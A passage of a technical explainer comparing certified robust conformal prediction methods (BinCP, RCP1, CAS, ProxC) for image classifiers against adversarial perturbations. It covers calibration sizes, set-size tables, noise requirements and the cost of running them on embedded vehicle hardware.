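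Zargarbashi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that the size of the calibration set affects the final performance, although they write that it doesn't. They used a tenth of 2,048 images for calibration, or about 205. With that many images and σ = 0.5, the formula predicts trivial sets, which contain all ten labels, at r = 0.75 for a 90% target but not for an 85% target, which needs only 178 images. For a 95% target, it predicts trivial sets already at r = 0.5, where 244 images are needed. All three predictions match their tables. A larger calibration set would have given informative sets in the two trivial cases.

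On ImageNet at r = 1, every prediction set unexpectedly contained all 1,000 labels. If σ was 0.5, as in the other ImageNet tests, calibrating on a tenth of the 50,000 images should have been enough to avoid this. A calibration set of 500 images, a tenth of the 5,000 used for a larger model, would explain the result.

BinCP avoids this problem because its radius lowers the required vote share and leaves the coverage target unchanged, so ten calibration images are enough to compute τ at any radius. However, a larger radius requires more copies of each image. To protect the vehicle at r = 1, an engineer needs either roughly 500 forward passes for every camera image or nearly 2,000 labelled images before the vehicle leaves.

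### Moving the work into calibration

A 2026 follow-up by Zargarbashi and colleagues, on certificates for single-label classifiers, suggests a way around this choice. It extends the proof of RCP1 to any yes-or-no error and adds a second way to calibrate. The engineer runs the model on many noisy copies of each calibration image to estimate how often the error occurs, raises each estimate to its Clopper–Pearson upper bound, raises that bound to its certified worst case, and averages the results. New images still need only one noisy copy.

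This replaces the convexity step with the actual distribution of β over the calibration images. If it carries over to prediction sets, as the general form of the theorem suggests, the radius would determine how many copies of each calibration image the engineer needs, rather than the minimum number of images. With r = 0.5, σ = 0.5, 99 images and a failure probability of 0.001, a calibration image whose true label is never missed in 10,000 copies would count as an error of 0.02. With 1,000 copies it would count as 0.10, which uses up the whole error budget. The engineer would thus run close to a million forward passes in the workshop to get by with fewer labelled images, while the vehicle would still run the model once per image.

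The 2026 method, ProxC, decides whether to trust a single label rather than returning a prediction set. For instance, it can check that the classifier's confidence on a noisy copy exceeds a calibrated level. It limits how often the system approves a label that an attack has changed. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5, r = 0.14 and a permitted error rate of 5%, ProxC approved 56% of the images, compared with 70% for ordinary randomized smoothing with 2,000 copies. The measured error rate was 2.3%.

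The decision took one forward pass, but choosing the label by majority vote took another 50, for a total of 51. If the system also ran the compute-intensive certificate on every image that ProxC rejected, it approved 72% and needed an average of 829 passes per image. RCP1 needs no such extra passes, because it computes all ten scores from the same noisy copy.

### What each method promises

The two methods give different guarantees. With BinCP, if the true label's vote share on the clean image is at least p, the label stays in the robust set under every permitted change, apart from a small probability of sampling error. With RCP1, an attacker can make the true label less likely to appear in the set. If that probability is β = 0.8 on the clean image, an attack at r/σ = 0.5 can reduce it to 0.63. RCP1 guarantees only that coverage stays at 90% or more when averaged over images, calibration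 sets and noise.

The threshold on a particular vehicle also depends on a single calibration set. With 99 calibration images and r = 0.25, RCP1's coverage on clean images averages 97%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points between calibration sets. The certificate guarantees at least 91.6% coverage under attack when clean coverage is 97%, but only 88.0% when clean coverage is one standard deviation lower, at 95.3%. BinCP's coverage is almost the same on attacked images as on clean ones, with a standard deviation of about three points. The two methods therefore vary by similar amounts under attack, and reducing the variation requires more calibration images with either one.

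### The noise has to be fresh

RCP1's certificate averages over the noise on the test image, with the calibration images, their noise and the threshold held fixed. It therefore holds even if the attacker knows the model and all of these fixed quantities. But if the attacker also knows the noise that the vehicle will add to the altered image, nothing is left to average over, and plain PGD can push the true label out of the prediction set.

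In their work on ProxC, Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the defender doesn't need to keep the seed secret permanently. Learning the noise added to yesterday's images doesn't help the attacker unless it reveals the noise added to today's.

RCP1's guarantee requires fresh noise, which is a problem for software that must return the same output for the same input. Fixing the seed makes the output repeatable but voids the guarantee. Deriving the noise from the image by a public rule doesn't help either, because an attacker can test thousands of slightly altered images offline and use one that happens to get unfavourable noise.

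If the requirement exists so that engineers can reproduce a fault, the vehicle can record the noise after each run. They can then replay the run exactly, and future noise stays unpredictable. If identical images must give identical sets in service, the vehicle could derive the noise from the image and a secret key. The protection would then depend on keeping that key secret, and an opponent who captured one vehicle might be able to read the key.

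BinCP with Gaussian noise has the same weakness in a milder form. Its confidence interval is valid only if the vehicle draws the 150 noisy copies after the attacker has chosen x̃. An attacker who knew all 150 noise patterns would have to remove votes on most of them at once. This is probably harder than defeating a single pattern, but the proof no longer rules it out. The exact ℓ1 version uses no secret noise, so it is the only one of these methods that can run in strictly deterministic software without a key.

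### Different sets for the same image

RCP1 can return different sets for the same image when the noise is redrawn. Suppose the scores for truck, bus, tractor and car reach RCP1's threshold on 95%, 80%, 55% and 5% of noise draws. Each label is then in the set with that probability, so tractor appears in just over half of runs and truck is missing from one in twenty. BinCP uses 150 draws. With the same vote shares, tractor gets about 82 votes and is practically always in the set, while car reaches the required 16 votes in fewer than 1% of runs.

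Zargarbashi and colleagues redrew the noise many times for each of a series of CIFAR-10 images and found that RCP1's set sizes varied considerably more than those of BinCP with 150 copies. The variation doesn't reduce coverage, because the guarantee already averages over the noise. But an operator may see three labels for a truck in one frame and an abstention in the next, although nothing in the scene has changed.

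The guarantee is void if the system keeps drawing new noise until a set has at most three labels, then shows that set. The set may be that small because the true label dropped out. Combining the labels from several runs into one set preserves the guarantee, since it can only add labels, but the sets grow and each run requires another forward pass.

The variation can also help the operator when the same truck stays in view. Suppose an attack has reduced the probability that RCP1's prediction set includes "truck" to 0.63. If the vehicle draws independent noise for each of ten otherwise identical frames, the chance that the label is missing from all ten is about 1 in 20,000. When BinCP misses a truck, it usually misses it in every frame, because its decision hardly depends on the draw. RCP1 loses this advantage on images where the attack has pushed the probability close to zero.

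## How much larger do the sets become, and are they still useful?

On CIFAR-10, vanilla prediction sets average about 1.4 labels. At a noise level of 0.5 and a certified radius of 0.25, BinCP with 2,000 noisy copies averages 2.8 and RCP1 averages 3.7. The vehicle's system abstains when a set has more than three labels, a limit that falls between the BinCP and RCP1 averages.

The table lists average set sizes for a coverage target of 90%. The vanilla figure is from Zargarbashi and colleagues' work on CAS. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski measured CAS and BinCP with 2,000 copies, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured RCP1, and the RSCP rows repeat Yan and colleagues' results. Outside the RSCP rows, the base models are ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, trained on noisy images by Cohen and colleagues. Each value marked ≈ is RCP1's average size plus the difference in size between BinCP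 and RCP1, read from a plot.

| Method | Dataset | σ | r | Noisy copies | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | CIFAR-10 | none | 0 | none | 1.41 |
| RSCP, uncorrected | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 256 | 2.11 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 256 | 2.29 |
| CAS | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2,000 | 2.18 |
| BinCP | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2,000 | 1.95 |
| BinCP | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 150 | ≈ 2.48 |
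| RCP1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 1 | 2.65 |
| CAS | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2,000 | 3.27 |
| BinCP | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2,000 | 2.84 |
| BinCP | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 150 | ≈ 3.83 |
| RCP1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 3.74 |
| RSCP, uncorrected | ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.25 | 256 | 16.6 |
| RSCP+ with PTT, Bernstein margin | ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.25 | 256 | 59.1 |
| RCP1 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 34.0 |

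The rows are not directly comparable. Yan and colleagues measured RSCP under attack and used 5,250 labelled images for tuning and calibration, while the CAS and BinCP experiments calibrated on 100 to 250. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reran RSCP+ with PTT on about 380 labelled images, BinCP's sets were smaller. The vanilla figure probably comes from APS scores and most of the others from class probabilities.

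ImageNet has fewer rows because most published comparisons on it are presented as graphs. CAS with 2,000 copies returned all 1,000 labels at a 90% target. RCP1's sets were about as large as those of BinCP with 64 to 128 copies, so BinCP's sets would contain about 34 labels with that many copies.

### Where the extra labels come from

RCP1's sets are vanilla sets on noisy images with a raised target, so we can separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the certificate. With a target of 85% and r = 0.12, the method calibrates at 89.9%, which is practically vanilla conformal prediction at 90% on images with one draw of noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues report an average of 2.44 labels for this setting. The noise alone therefore adds about one label to the vanilla 1.41, before there is any guarantee against attacks. Protecting a 90% target at r = 0.25 requires calibrating at 96.3%, which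 adds another 1.3 labels.

Running the model on many copies recovers part of this loss. At r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, RCP1 with one copy and BinCP with 2,000 both cover about 96% of clean images, but RCP1's sets contain 0.9 more labels on average. With one copy, an unlucky noise draw can lower the true label's score or raise a wrong one's, and the threshold has to be low enough to allow for that.

The sampling margin affects set size for every method that estimates a score. BinCP's average set falls from about 3.83 labels with 150 copies to 2.84 with 2,000, at the same radius and noise level. These two figures come from different papers, so some of the gap may have other causes. A version of CAS that protects against tampering with the calibration images gives a cleaner comparison. With 10,000 copies, the finite-sample correction increased its average set from 2.47 to 3.17 labels at r = 0.12,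 and from 4.48 to 7.32 at r = 0.25.

With more classes, more wrong labels score just below the threshold, so the sets grow faster as r increases. Between r = 0.06 and r = 0.25, RCP1's average set size grows by 39% on CIFAR-10 (from 2.68 to 3.74) and by 142% on ImageNet (from 14.0 to 34.0). RCP1 has no sampling margin, so the margin can't explain the difference. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that CAS and BinCP gave ImageNet sets of similar size without the margin, but that adding it enlarged CAS's sets far more.

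Relative to the number of classes, though, the ImageNet sets are smaller. They exclude 96.6% of the labels on average, compared with 63% on CIFAR-10.

### How much noise to add

The certificate depends on r/σ, so more noise makes the sets grow more slowly with the radius. But more noise hides more of the image, so the sets start out larger. The table shows both effects on CIFAR-10 at a 90% target, with each model trained at the noise level it runs at. BinCP uses 2,000 copies. A dash means no published value for class probabilities.

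| Method | σ | r = 0.06 | r = 0.12 | r = 0.18 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.37 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BinCP | 0.12 | 1.48 | 1.67 | 1.95 | 2.37 | – | – | – |
| BinCP | 0.25 | 1.84 | 1.95 | 2.13 | 2.39 | 2.86 | 3.48 | – |
| BinCP | 0.5 | 2.43 | 2.56 | 2.67 | 2.84 | 3.18 | 3.52 | 4.29 |
| RCP1 | 0.25 | 2.16 | 2.65 | 3.32 | 4.18 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| RCP1 | 0.5 | 2.68 | 2.94 | 3.24 | 3.74 | 4.50 | 5.30 | 10 |

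For BinCP, doubling the noise starts to give smaller sets only when the radius reaches about twice the smaller noise level. Noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25 give almost the same set size at r = 0.25, as do 0.25 and 0.5 at r = 0.5. When the radius is around three times the noise level, the sets are no longer useful. With APS scores, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski got ten labels in every set at r = 0.37 with σ = 0.12, and at r = 0.75 with σ = 0.25. The cause is the sampling margin. At r/σ = 3, an attack can reduce a vote share from 60% to 0.3%. With the vehicle's settings, a label that got no votes from 2,000 copies could still have a true share of 0.6%, which is above 0.3%, so BinCP can't exclude it.

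RCP1 starts to benefit from the stronger noise at a much smaller radius, somewhere between r = 0.12 and r = 0.18. At σ = 0.25, its sets are trivial from r = 0.37 upward, because the raised target then needs more calibration images than the experiment had.

The best noise level differs between the two methods, so comparing them at a single level can favour one of them. At r = 0.25, RCP1 gives its smallest sets with σ = 0.5 (3.74 labels), while BinCP with 150 copies gives its smallest with σ = 0.25 (about 3.08). If each method uses the better of these two noise levels, RCP1 matches BinCP run with roughly 90 copies.

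### A model that can cope with the noise

The noise level in training matters as much as the noise level in use. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski ran BinCP with σ = 0.5 on a model trained at σ = 0.12, and the average set at r = 0.25 had 9.22 labels. Training at 0.5 and running at 0.12 gave 3.55, compared with 2.37 when both were 0.12. An engineer unsure of the final noise level should therefore train with too much noise rather than too little. CAS produced large sets in both mismatched cases, averaging 10 and 9.33 labels respectively.

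Another approach is to remove the noise before classifying. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a pipeline in which a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images, cleans the noisy copy. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, then classifies the result. The certificate covers the two networks together as one function.

Zargarbashi and colleagues used this pipeline with RCP1. For CIFAR-10, they combined a diffusion model of 50 million parameters with a transformer that is 97.9% accurate on clean images. For ImageNet, the diffusion model had 552 million parameters, and the classifier had 305 million and was 88.6% accurate. They report smaller sets than with the ResNets. Better recognition shrinks the sets because it raises the true labels' scores on the calibration images, which raises the threshold. The pipeline suits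 a method that needs only one copy of each image, since 150 copies would mean running both networks 150 times.

### Paying for protection when nobody attacks

Lowering the threshold adds labels to the prediction sets. On clean images, these sometimes include the true label, so coverage exceeds the target. At r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, clean coverage on CIFAR-10 was 97.4% for CAS, 96.2% for BinCP and 96.6% for RCP1. At r = 0.5, it was between 98% and 99% for all three. RCP1's coverage was close to its raised targets of 96.3% and 98.9%.

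Vanilla coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1) if no scores tie. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that robust coverage has no such upper limit, because the attacker may change each image differently and the altered images are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration set.

If nobody attacks the vehicle, the sets are still larger on every image, but they miss the true label in about 4% of cases instead of 10%. This improvement is of little use to an operator who would have accepted 10%.

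As with RSCP, the engineer can keep the smaller sets and accept a weaker guarantee. If RCP1 is calibrated at 90%, the sets average about 2.44 labels, and coverage under any attack with r = 0.25 is at least 78%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the operator expects an attack.

### The radius that costs nothing

A small radius may not enlarge the set for a particular image at all, because no label's score lies just below the threshold. Take the smoothed scores of the truck image, with a threshold of 0.10 and "car" next in line at 0.05. RSCP admits "car" once r/σ reaches

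Φ⁻¹(0.10) − Φ⁻¹(0.05) = 0.36.

With σ = 0.5, this happens at r = 0.18. Up to that radius, protection adds no labels to this set.

Zargarbashi and colleagues call this the size-preserving radius and average it over the test images to compare methods. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, it was consistently larger for CAS than for RSCP, because a tighter certificate requires a smaller drop in the threshold. Protection up to this radius adds no labels relative to a method that already smooths its scores, but the comparison leaves out the labels that the noise itself adds.

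### Why the average misleads

Average set size is a poor measure of how useful the sets are to an operator. Zargarbashi and colleagues give an example with 1,000 classes. One method returns a single label for half the images and all 1,000 for the rest, an average of about 500. Another returns 100 labels for every image. The second method has the smaller average, but an operator could act only on the single labels that the first returns for half the images.

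As in the set-size game, the average set size doesn't determine how often the vehicle's system abstains. If every set has at least one label, RCP1's average of 3.74 is compatible with any abstention rate from 11% to 91%.

The share of small sets is more informative. Zargarbashi and colleagues report it for RCP1 on ImageNet with a ResNet. They don't state the noise level for these results, but the coverage figures are consistent with σ = 0.5.

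| r | Average size | At most 1 label | At most 3 | At most 5 | At most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14.0 | 13.9% | 31.1% | 43.0% | 62.6% |
| 0.25 | 34.0 | 8.2% | 20.1% | 28.8% | 43.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 3.6% | 10.4% | 16.0% | 25.2% |
| 0.75 | 275.2 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At r = 0.25, 43% of the sets have at most ten labels, but a minority of very large sets raises the average to 34. Under the vehicle's rule, a system with these results would abstain on 80% of images at r = 0.25 and on 69% even at r = 0.06. Classifying images into a thousand classes is much harder than classifying them into the vehicle's ten, but an engineer adding many more vehicle types to the labels should still expect larger sets and more abstentions.

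Small sets can have lower coverage than the average, so Zargarbashi and colleagues also measured coverage separately for sets of at most 1, 3, 5 and 10 labels. It was above the target in every setup. This is good news for an operator who acts only on small sets, but it was observed only on these datasets and models, so the engineer would have to repeat the measurement on the vehicle's own images.

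### People who decide with prediction sets

Ultimately, a prediction set is useful if it helps the operator make better decisions. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cite a 2024 study by Jesse Cresswell and colleagues, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, as evidence that prediction sets make people faster and more accurate.

That supports showing people sets, but it doesn't settle whether they benefit from larger robust ones. On a clean image, a robust set rules out no more labels than the vanilla set with the same smoothed scores, but it is wrong less often, and the operator may trust it more. Coverage and set size can't show which effect is stronger at three or four labels out of ten, so that would take an experiment with people. The vehicle's limit of three labels is a guess that those two measures can't check either.

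### A derived limit on inflation

Robust coverage doesn't limit how many labels an attacker can add, but the Gaussian certificate does. The limit takes three lines to derive. Suppose the defender knows the smoothed scores exactly and uses RSCP with threshold q on the Φ⁻¹ scale. Let x be the clean image, x̃ the attacked one, and y any label in the robust set for x̃. Then

Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x̃, y)) ≥ q − r/σ, because y is in the set,
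Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x, y)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x̃, y)) − r/σ, by the certificate, and so
Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x, y)) ≥ q − 2r/σ.

The last line is the condition for y to be in the clean image's set at radius 2r. Together with the proof of robust coverage, this gives

C₀(x) ⊆ C_r(x̃) ⊆ C₂ᵣ(x).

For any attack within the ball, the altered image's set contains the clean image's vanilla set and lies inside the clean image's set for twice the radius. The same argument works for BinCP if vote shares replace smoothed scores and Φ⁻¹(p) replaces q. It also works for BinCP's exact ℓ1 version, whose certificate subtracts a fixed amount from the vote share.

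In the earlier BinCP example, "car" had a vote share of 0.05. Suppose the other six labels had lower shares. At r = 0.5, twice an attacker's budget of 0.25, the required share is 0.23, so the clean image's set at that radius contains only truck, bus and tractor. The attacker therefore can't get a fourth label into the set or make the system abstain on this truck.

Zargarbashi and colleagues note that an upper bound of this kind requires the clean test image, which the vehicle doesn't have. But in the workshop, the engineer can compute the sets for radius 2r on a held-out sample of clean images and count how many sets have more than three labels. If 12% of the sets are that large, no attack within r can push the abstention rate above about 12% on images from the same source.

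The published averages give a rough idea of the limit, although they include sampling corrections that the derivation leaves out. With σ = 0.5 and 2,000 copies, BinCP's sets average 2.84 labels at r = 0.25 and 3.52 at r = 0.5, so an attacker with a budget of 0.25 could add up to about 0.7 labels per image on average. With σ = 0.25, the average could rise from 2.39 to 3.48.

The limit also helps in choosing the noise level. At r = 0.25, σ = 0.12 and σ = 0.25 give sets of nearly equal size on clean images. But at σ = 0.12, the sets for twice that radius (r = 0.5) are almost certainly trivial, because with APS scores they already contained all ten labels at r = 0.37. The derivation then puts no useful limit on inflation, so σ = 0.25 is the better choice.

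RCP1's sets change with the noise, so the limit applies to the probability that a label enters the set. A label that enters the clean image's set with probability β enters the attacked image's set with probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + r/σ). If "car" enters the clean image's set on 5% of runs, an attack with r/σ = 0.5 can raise that to at most 13%. If the other six labels never reach the threshold, the system abstains on this truck in at most 13% of runs.

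## Can an embedded computer afford the forward passes?

Smoothing methods spend nearly all their time running the model. If one forward pass takes time t and the method uses m noisy copies, then

time per camera image ≈ m · t.

Calibrating on n images takes n · m · t and is done only once. Computing the certificates adds so little time that Zargarbashi and colleagues leave it out of their timings. The number of passes per image, m, is 1 for RCP1, about 150 for BinCP and 10,000 for CAS, so whether the vehicle's own computer can run a method fast enough depends on how long each pass takes.

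Zargarbashi and colleagues timed the pipeline of a diffusion model and a vision transformer on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor. Processing 1,000 ImageNet images took 33 seconds with one noisy copy of each image and 71 minutes with 128 copies. For CIFAR-10, where the networks are smaller, the times were 1 second and 2 minutes 19 seconds, respectively. These are estimates, scaled from a full run on the assumption that time grows in proportion to the number of images and copies. One pass through the pipeline takes about 33 ms for an ImageNet image and 1.1 ms for a CIFAR-10 image.

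NVIDIA also sells the Jetson Orin family of small computers for robots and vehicles, which runs from the Nano through the NX to the AGX. On the ResNet-50 classifier, NVIDIA reports 756,960 images per second for eight H200 processors, a later version of the H100, or about 95,000 each. The AGX Orin processes 6,424 per second, roughly a fifteenth as many as one H200. If the same ratio held for the diffusion pipeline, which is only a guess, one pass would take about half a second for an ImageNet image and 16 ms for a CIFAR-10 image. Even a single noisy copy can therefore take too long to process if the model is large enough.

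### Thirty frames a second

At 30 frames per second, a new image arrives every 33.3 ms. If each forward pass takes 5 ms, six passes fit between two frames, and RCP1 needs only one. At that speed, BinCP's 150 copies take 0.75 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 50 km/h covers about 10 m. Processing 10,000 copies takes 50 seconds, during which the vehicle covers nearly 700 m.

Measured times fall both above and below 5 ms. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition on the Orin Nano, reports that ResNet-50 takes 21.85 ms per detected sign in 32-bit arithmetic. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning for Edge AI via Knowledge Distillation on MobileViT* (2026) reports 3.6 ms for a ResNet on the same board. NVIDIA's *Jetson Benchmarks* lists 0.64 ms on the AGX Orin with TensorRT, the company's software for speeding up trained networks.

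A lighter network isn't always faster, so the engineer has to time the actual model on the actual board. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, MobileNetV3, which was designed for small devices, took 21.69 ms, about the same as ResNet-50, and EfficientNet-B3 took 41.80 ms. Yet *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026), which compiles published benchmarks, finds that the older MobileNetV1 and V2 offer the best compromise between speed and accuracy on mid-range devices.

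### Running the copies together

The budget of six passes applies only if the computer runs them one after another. Noisy copies don't depend on each other, so a processor can run many at once and use its arithmetic units more fully. NVIDIA's figures come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures speed both with one input at a time and with all inputs available at the start. The AGX Orin would process about 1,560 images per second in the first case and processes 6,424 in the second. The second figure applies to smoothing because the system can make all 150 copies as soon as the camera image arrives.

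| Board and conditions | Source | Passes in 33.3 ms | 150 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano, 32-bit, one at a time | *Beyond Benchmarks* | 1 | 3.3 s | 219 s |
| Orin Nano, 15 W mode | *Efficient Few-Shot Learning for Edge AI via Knowledge Distillation on MobileViT* | 9 | 0.54 s | 36 s |
| Orin NX, low power, batched | NVIDIA | 56 | 0.09 s | 5.9 s |
| Orin NX, batched | NVIDIA | 88 | 0.06 s | 3.8 s |
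| AGX Orin, low power, batched | NVIDIA | 117 | 0.04 s | 2.8 s |
| AGX Orin, batched | NVIDIA | 214 | 0.02 s | 1.6 s |

The largest board could thus run BinCP on every frame, using 23 of the 33 ms, if the processor has nothing else to do and the engineer can match NVIDIA's tuning. This is much better than the 5 ms budget suggested. The figures come from v3.1, an older round of the benchmark. The 2026 round added YOLOv11, an object detector, to the tests for small devices, according to the announcement *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*.

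MLPerf's images are 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many pixels as the vehicle's, so a classifier for small images may be even faster. But the benchmark doesn't include the time to generate the noise. Making 150 noisy copies of an image requires 22.6 million Gaussian values at MLPerf's image size and 460,800 at the vehicle's.

Memory is less of an obstacle. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that RCP1 needs m times less memory than the other smoothing methods, which is true if those methods hold all their copies at once. In 32-bit form, 10,000 copies of a 224 by 224 image would alone take up 6 GB. But BinCP can process the copies in small batches, adding up the votes and discarding the images after each batch, so it has to store only ten vote counts between batches.

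### Fewer frames, and only the objects in them

A truck usually stays in view for several seconds, so the system doesn't need a new prediction set 30 times per second. With a 5 ms pass, it could run BinCP on one frame per second and still have a quarter of the processor's time left. It should take these frames at fixed intervals rather than choose them with a quick test of the image content. An attacker can influence which frames pass such a test, and those frames may no longer resemble the calibration images.

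Many systems detect objects first and then classify each one separately. Classifying k objects then takes k · m · t. With BinCP, five vehicles require 750 passes, which take 3.75 seconds at 5 ms each or 0.12 seconds at the AGX Orin's batched rate. The pipeline in *Beyond Benchmarks* reached 27 frames per second with one pass per detected sign, so even a second copy of each sign would slow it down considerably. The engineer also has to calibrate on crops from the same detector, since a crop that cuts off half a truck gives different scores from a centred photograph.

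The classifier and the detector can run on different processors. Besides its graphics processor, the Orin NX has two neural network accelerators, which together provide 40 of its 100 trillion operations per second. *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026) ran 8-bit classifiers entirely on these accelerators, in batches of 16. It measured speed in the board's 25 W mode because the fastest mode doesn't reflect normal limits on power and heat.

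### Energy

The energy of a pass is its power multiplied by its duration. Running the ResNet on the Orin Nano takes 3.6 ms at 19.9 W, or 72 mJ per pass, so 150 copies use 10.7 J. NVIDIA's low-power result for the Orin NX works out to 8.9 mJ per pass, or 1.3 J for 150. If anything, this figure overstates the chip's own energy use, because MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* rules require measuring the whole system's power at the wall.

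With one pass per frame, the Orin Nano would be busy 11% of the time. It draws 4.0 W when idle, so its average would be about 5.7 W, compared with 19.9 W if it ran noisy copies continuously. Over an hour, the difference is 14 watt-hours. This hardly matters on a truck with its engine running, but it can shorten the flight of a small battery-powered aircraft.

Dedicated accelerators do more work per watt. *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) gives about 13 trillion operations per second at 1.5 W for the Hailo-8L, and up to 40 trillion at 15 W for the Orin Nano. At these rated speeds, the Hailo-8L does about three times as many operations per watt. Most such chips reach their rated speeds only with 8-bit numbers, so the engineer has to know whether the guarantee still holds for an 8-bit model.

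### Does the guarantee survive 8-bit arithmetic?

Rounding inside the network doesn't invalidate the smoothing certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain in their work on ProxC that the certificate holds for any measurable function with values between 0 and 1. An 8-bit network meets this condition as well as a 32-bit one. The worst-case function in the Neyman–Pearson argument already jumps straight from 1 to 0, so the small steps that rounding adds to the scores can't weaken the guarantee.

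The engineer has to calibrate with the 8-bit model. If the 32-bit version gave a threshold of 0.10 and conversion lowered the true label's score on difficult images by 0.02, every image whose true label used to score between 0.10 and 0.12 would lose that label from its prediction set, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Conversion also requires choosing a numerical range for each layer from sample images. The sample images should be noisy, because noise at σ = 0.5 can push values outside the range that clean images need, and they shouldn't come from the calibration set.

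The last layer should use more than 8 bits. RCP1's threshold at r = 0.5 is the lowest of 99 calibration scores. If the output has only 256 levels, that score could easily round to zero, and every prediction set would then contain all ten labels.

Errors in the noise are more serious than errors in the network, because the proof assumes Gaussian noise. Suppose a simple generator redraws any value beyond three standard deviations, and an attacker uses a budget of 0.25 to raise all 3,072 image values equally, with σ = 0.5. About 12% of the noisy copies of the clean image would then contain a value too low to occur in any noisy copy of the altered one. A label that won votes only on those copies would fall from a vote share of 12% to zero, although the Gaussian certificate gives a lower bound of nearly 5%. With a cut-off of six standard deviations, the share of such copies would be about two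 in ten million.

Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has a subtler flaw. A noise generator can return only finitely many values, and adding them to pixel values of 0.40 and 0.41 gives two lists of sums that may differ in their last digits. A contrived function could use those digits to distinguish the two images, as if their clouds of noisy copies didn't overlap. A trained classifier is very unlikely to do this, but the certificate is supposed to hold for any classifier.

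Using whole numbers avoids the problem. Suppose the clean and altered images both consist of whole brightness steps, as camera files do, and the system rounds the noise to whole steps before adding it. Integer addition is exact, and the result is the same as adding unrounded noise to the image and then rounding the sum. That last rounding step counts as part of the network, so the certificate applies. If the distribution of each rounded noise value is off by at most one part in a billion, all 3,072 together are off by at most about three parts in a million. The engineer can allow for this error in the same way as for sampling error.

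Clipping the noisy image to the range from 0 to 255 is harmless, but clipping the noise before adding it repeats the error of the low-compute generator. Rounding the image before adding noise is also risky if software has resized it, because a tiny change can push every value across a rounding boundary. In the worst case, this adds 0.217 to the ℓ2 length of the attacker's change, almost doubling a budget of 0.25. The engineer can avoid this by defining the budget on the image after resizing and rounding.

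### Stopping when the answer is clear

BinCP's two sampling corrections are separate, so the engineer can use more copies in calibration than the vehicle uses later. With 10,000 copies of each of the 99 calibration images, the required vote share rises from 0.24 to about 0.38. A label would then need about 33 of 150 votes to enter the set, instead of 16. The extra calibration takes 83 minutes on a board that runs a forward pass in 5 ms, and it adds no passes when the vehicle is in service.

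The vehicle can also use fewer copies by stopping early. A label with a vote share of 0.05 is clearly below 0.38 long before the 150th copy. But the system can't recompute the Clopper–Pearson interval after each copy and stop as soon as the interval excludes 0.38, because each recomputation is another chance for the interval to be wrong. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that are all correct at the same time with probability at least 1 − α, however long the sampling continues.

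He builds them in two ways. In the first, the system checks the votes only after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on copies, and the k-th check is allowed a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to α. The second uses an imaginary betting game. For each candidate vote share p, a gambler bets on whether the next copy will be a vote, at odds that would be fair if p were correct. If the game is fair, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α times the starting sum is at most α, so the system can reject p once the money reaches that level.

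On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.5, the betting method needed 531 copies on average to decide whether a single-label prediction was robust, and the doubling method needed 635. An earlier scheme, which tried 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies in turn, needed 1,976. At a radius of 2, the betting method needed 2,130 copies and the earlier scheme 4,623.

Voráček's experiments cover single-label certificates, but a BinCP vote share is the same kind of quantity. By a rough calculation with a failure probability of 0.00001 per label, the betting method would exclude the label with a share of 0.05 after about 45 copies. It would need nearly 20,000 copies for a label with a share of 0.36, just below the requirement. BinCP needs proof only to exclude a label, so the system can stop at any fixed limit and leave the undecided labels in the set. This doesn't reduce coverage, but the set may be larger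 than necessary.

### Reusing old samples

Vehicles receive software updates, and each new version of the classifier must be recalibrated. Voráček mentions a method by Shubham Ugare and colleagues that carries certification results over from one network to a related one, as do Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) in *RRISE*.

For example, suppose the old version's vote share on a calibration image is known almost exactly to be 0.60. The engineer runs both versions on the same 1,000 noisy copies, and they agree on every vote. At the failure probability that BinCP allows per label, the two versions could differ on at most about 1.2% of all possible copies, so the new share lies between 0.588 and 0.612. Estimating it from scratch with 1,000 copies would leave an uncertainty of nearly 0.07 in each direction. This saves work only during calibration, because the system has no old samples for a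 new camera image.

### Predicting the result of smoothing

RRISE replaces sampling on the vehicle with a second network, the surrogate. Park and colleagues run the classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and record the share of votes for each label. They train the surrogate to predict these shares with one forward pass on the clean image.

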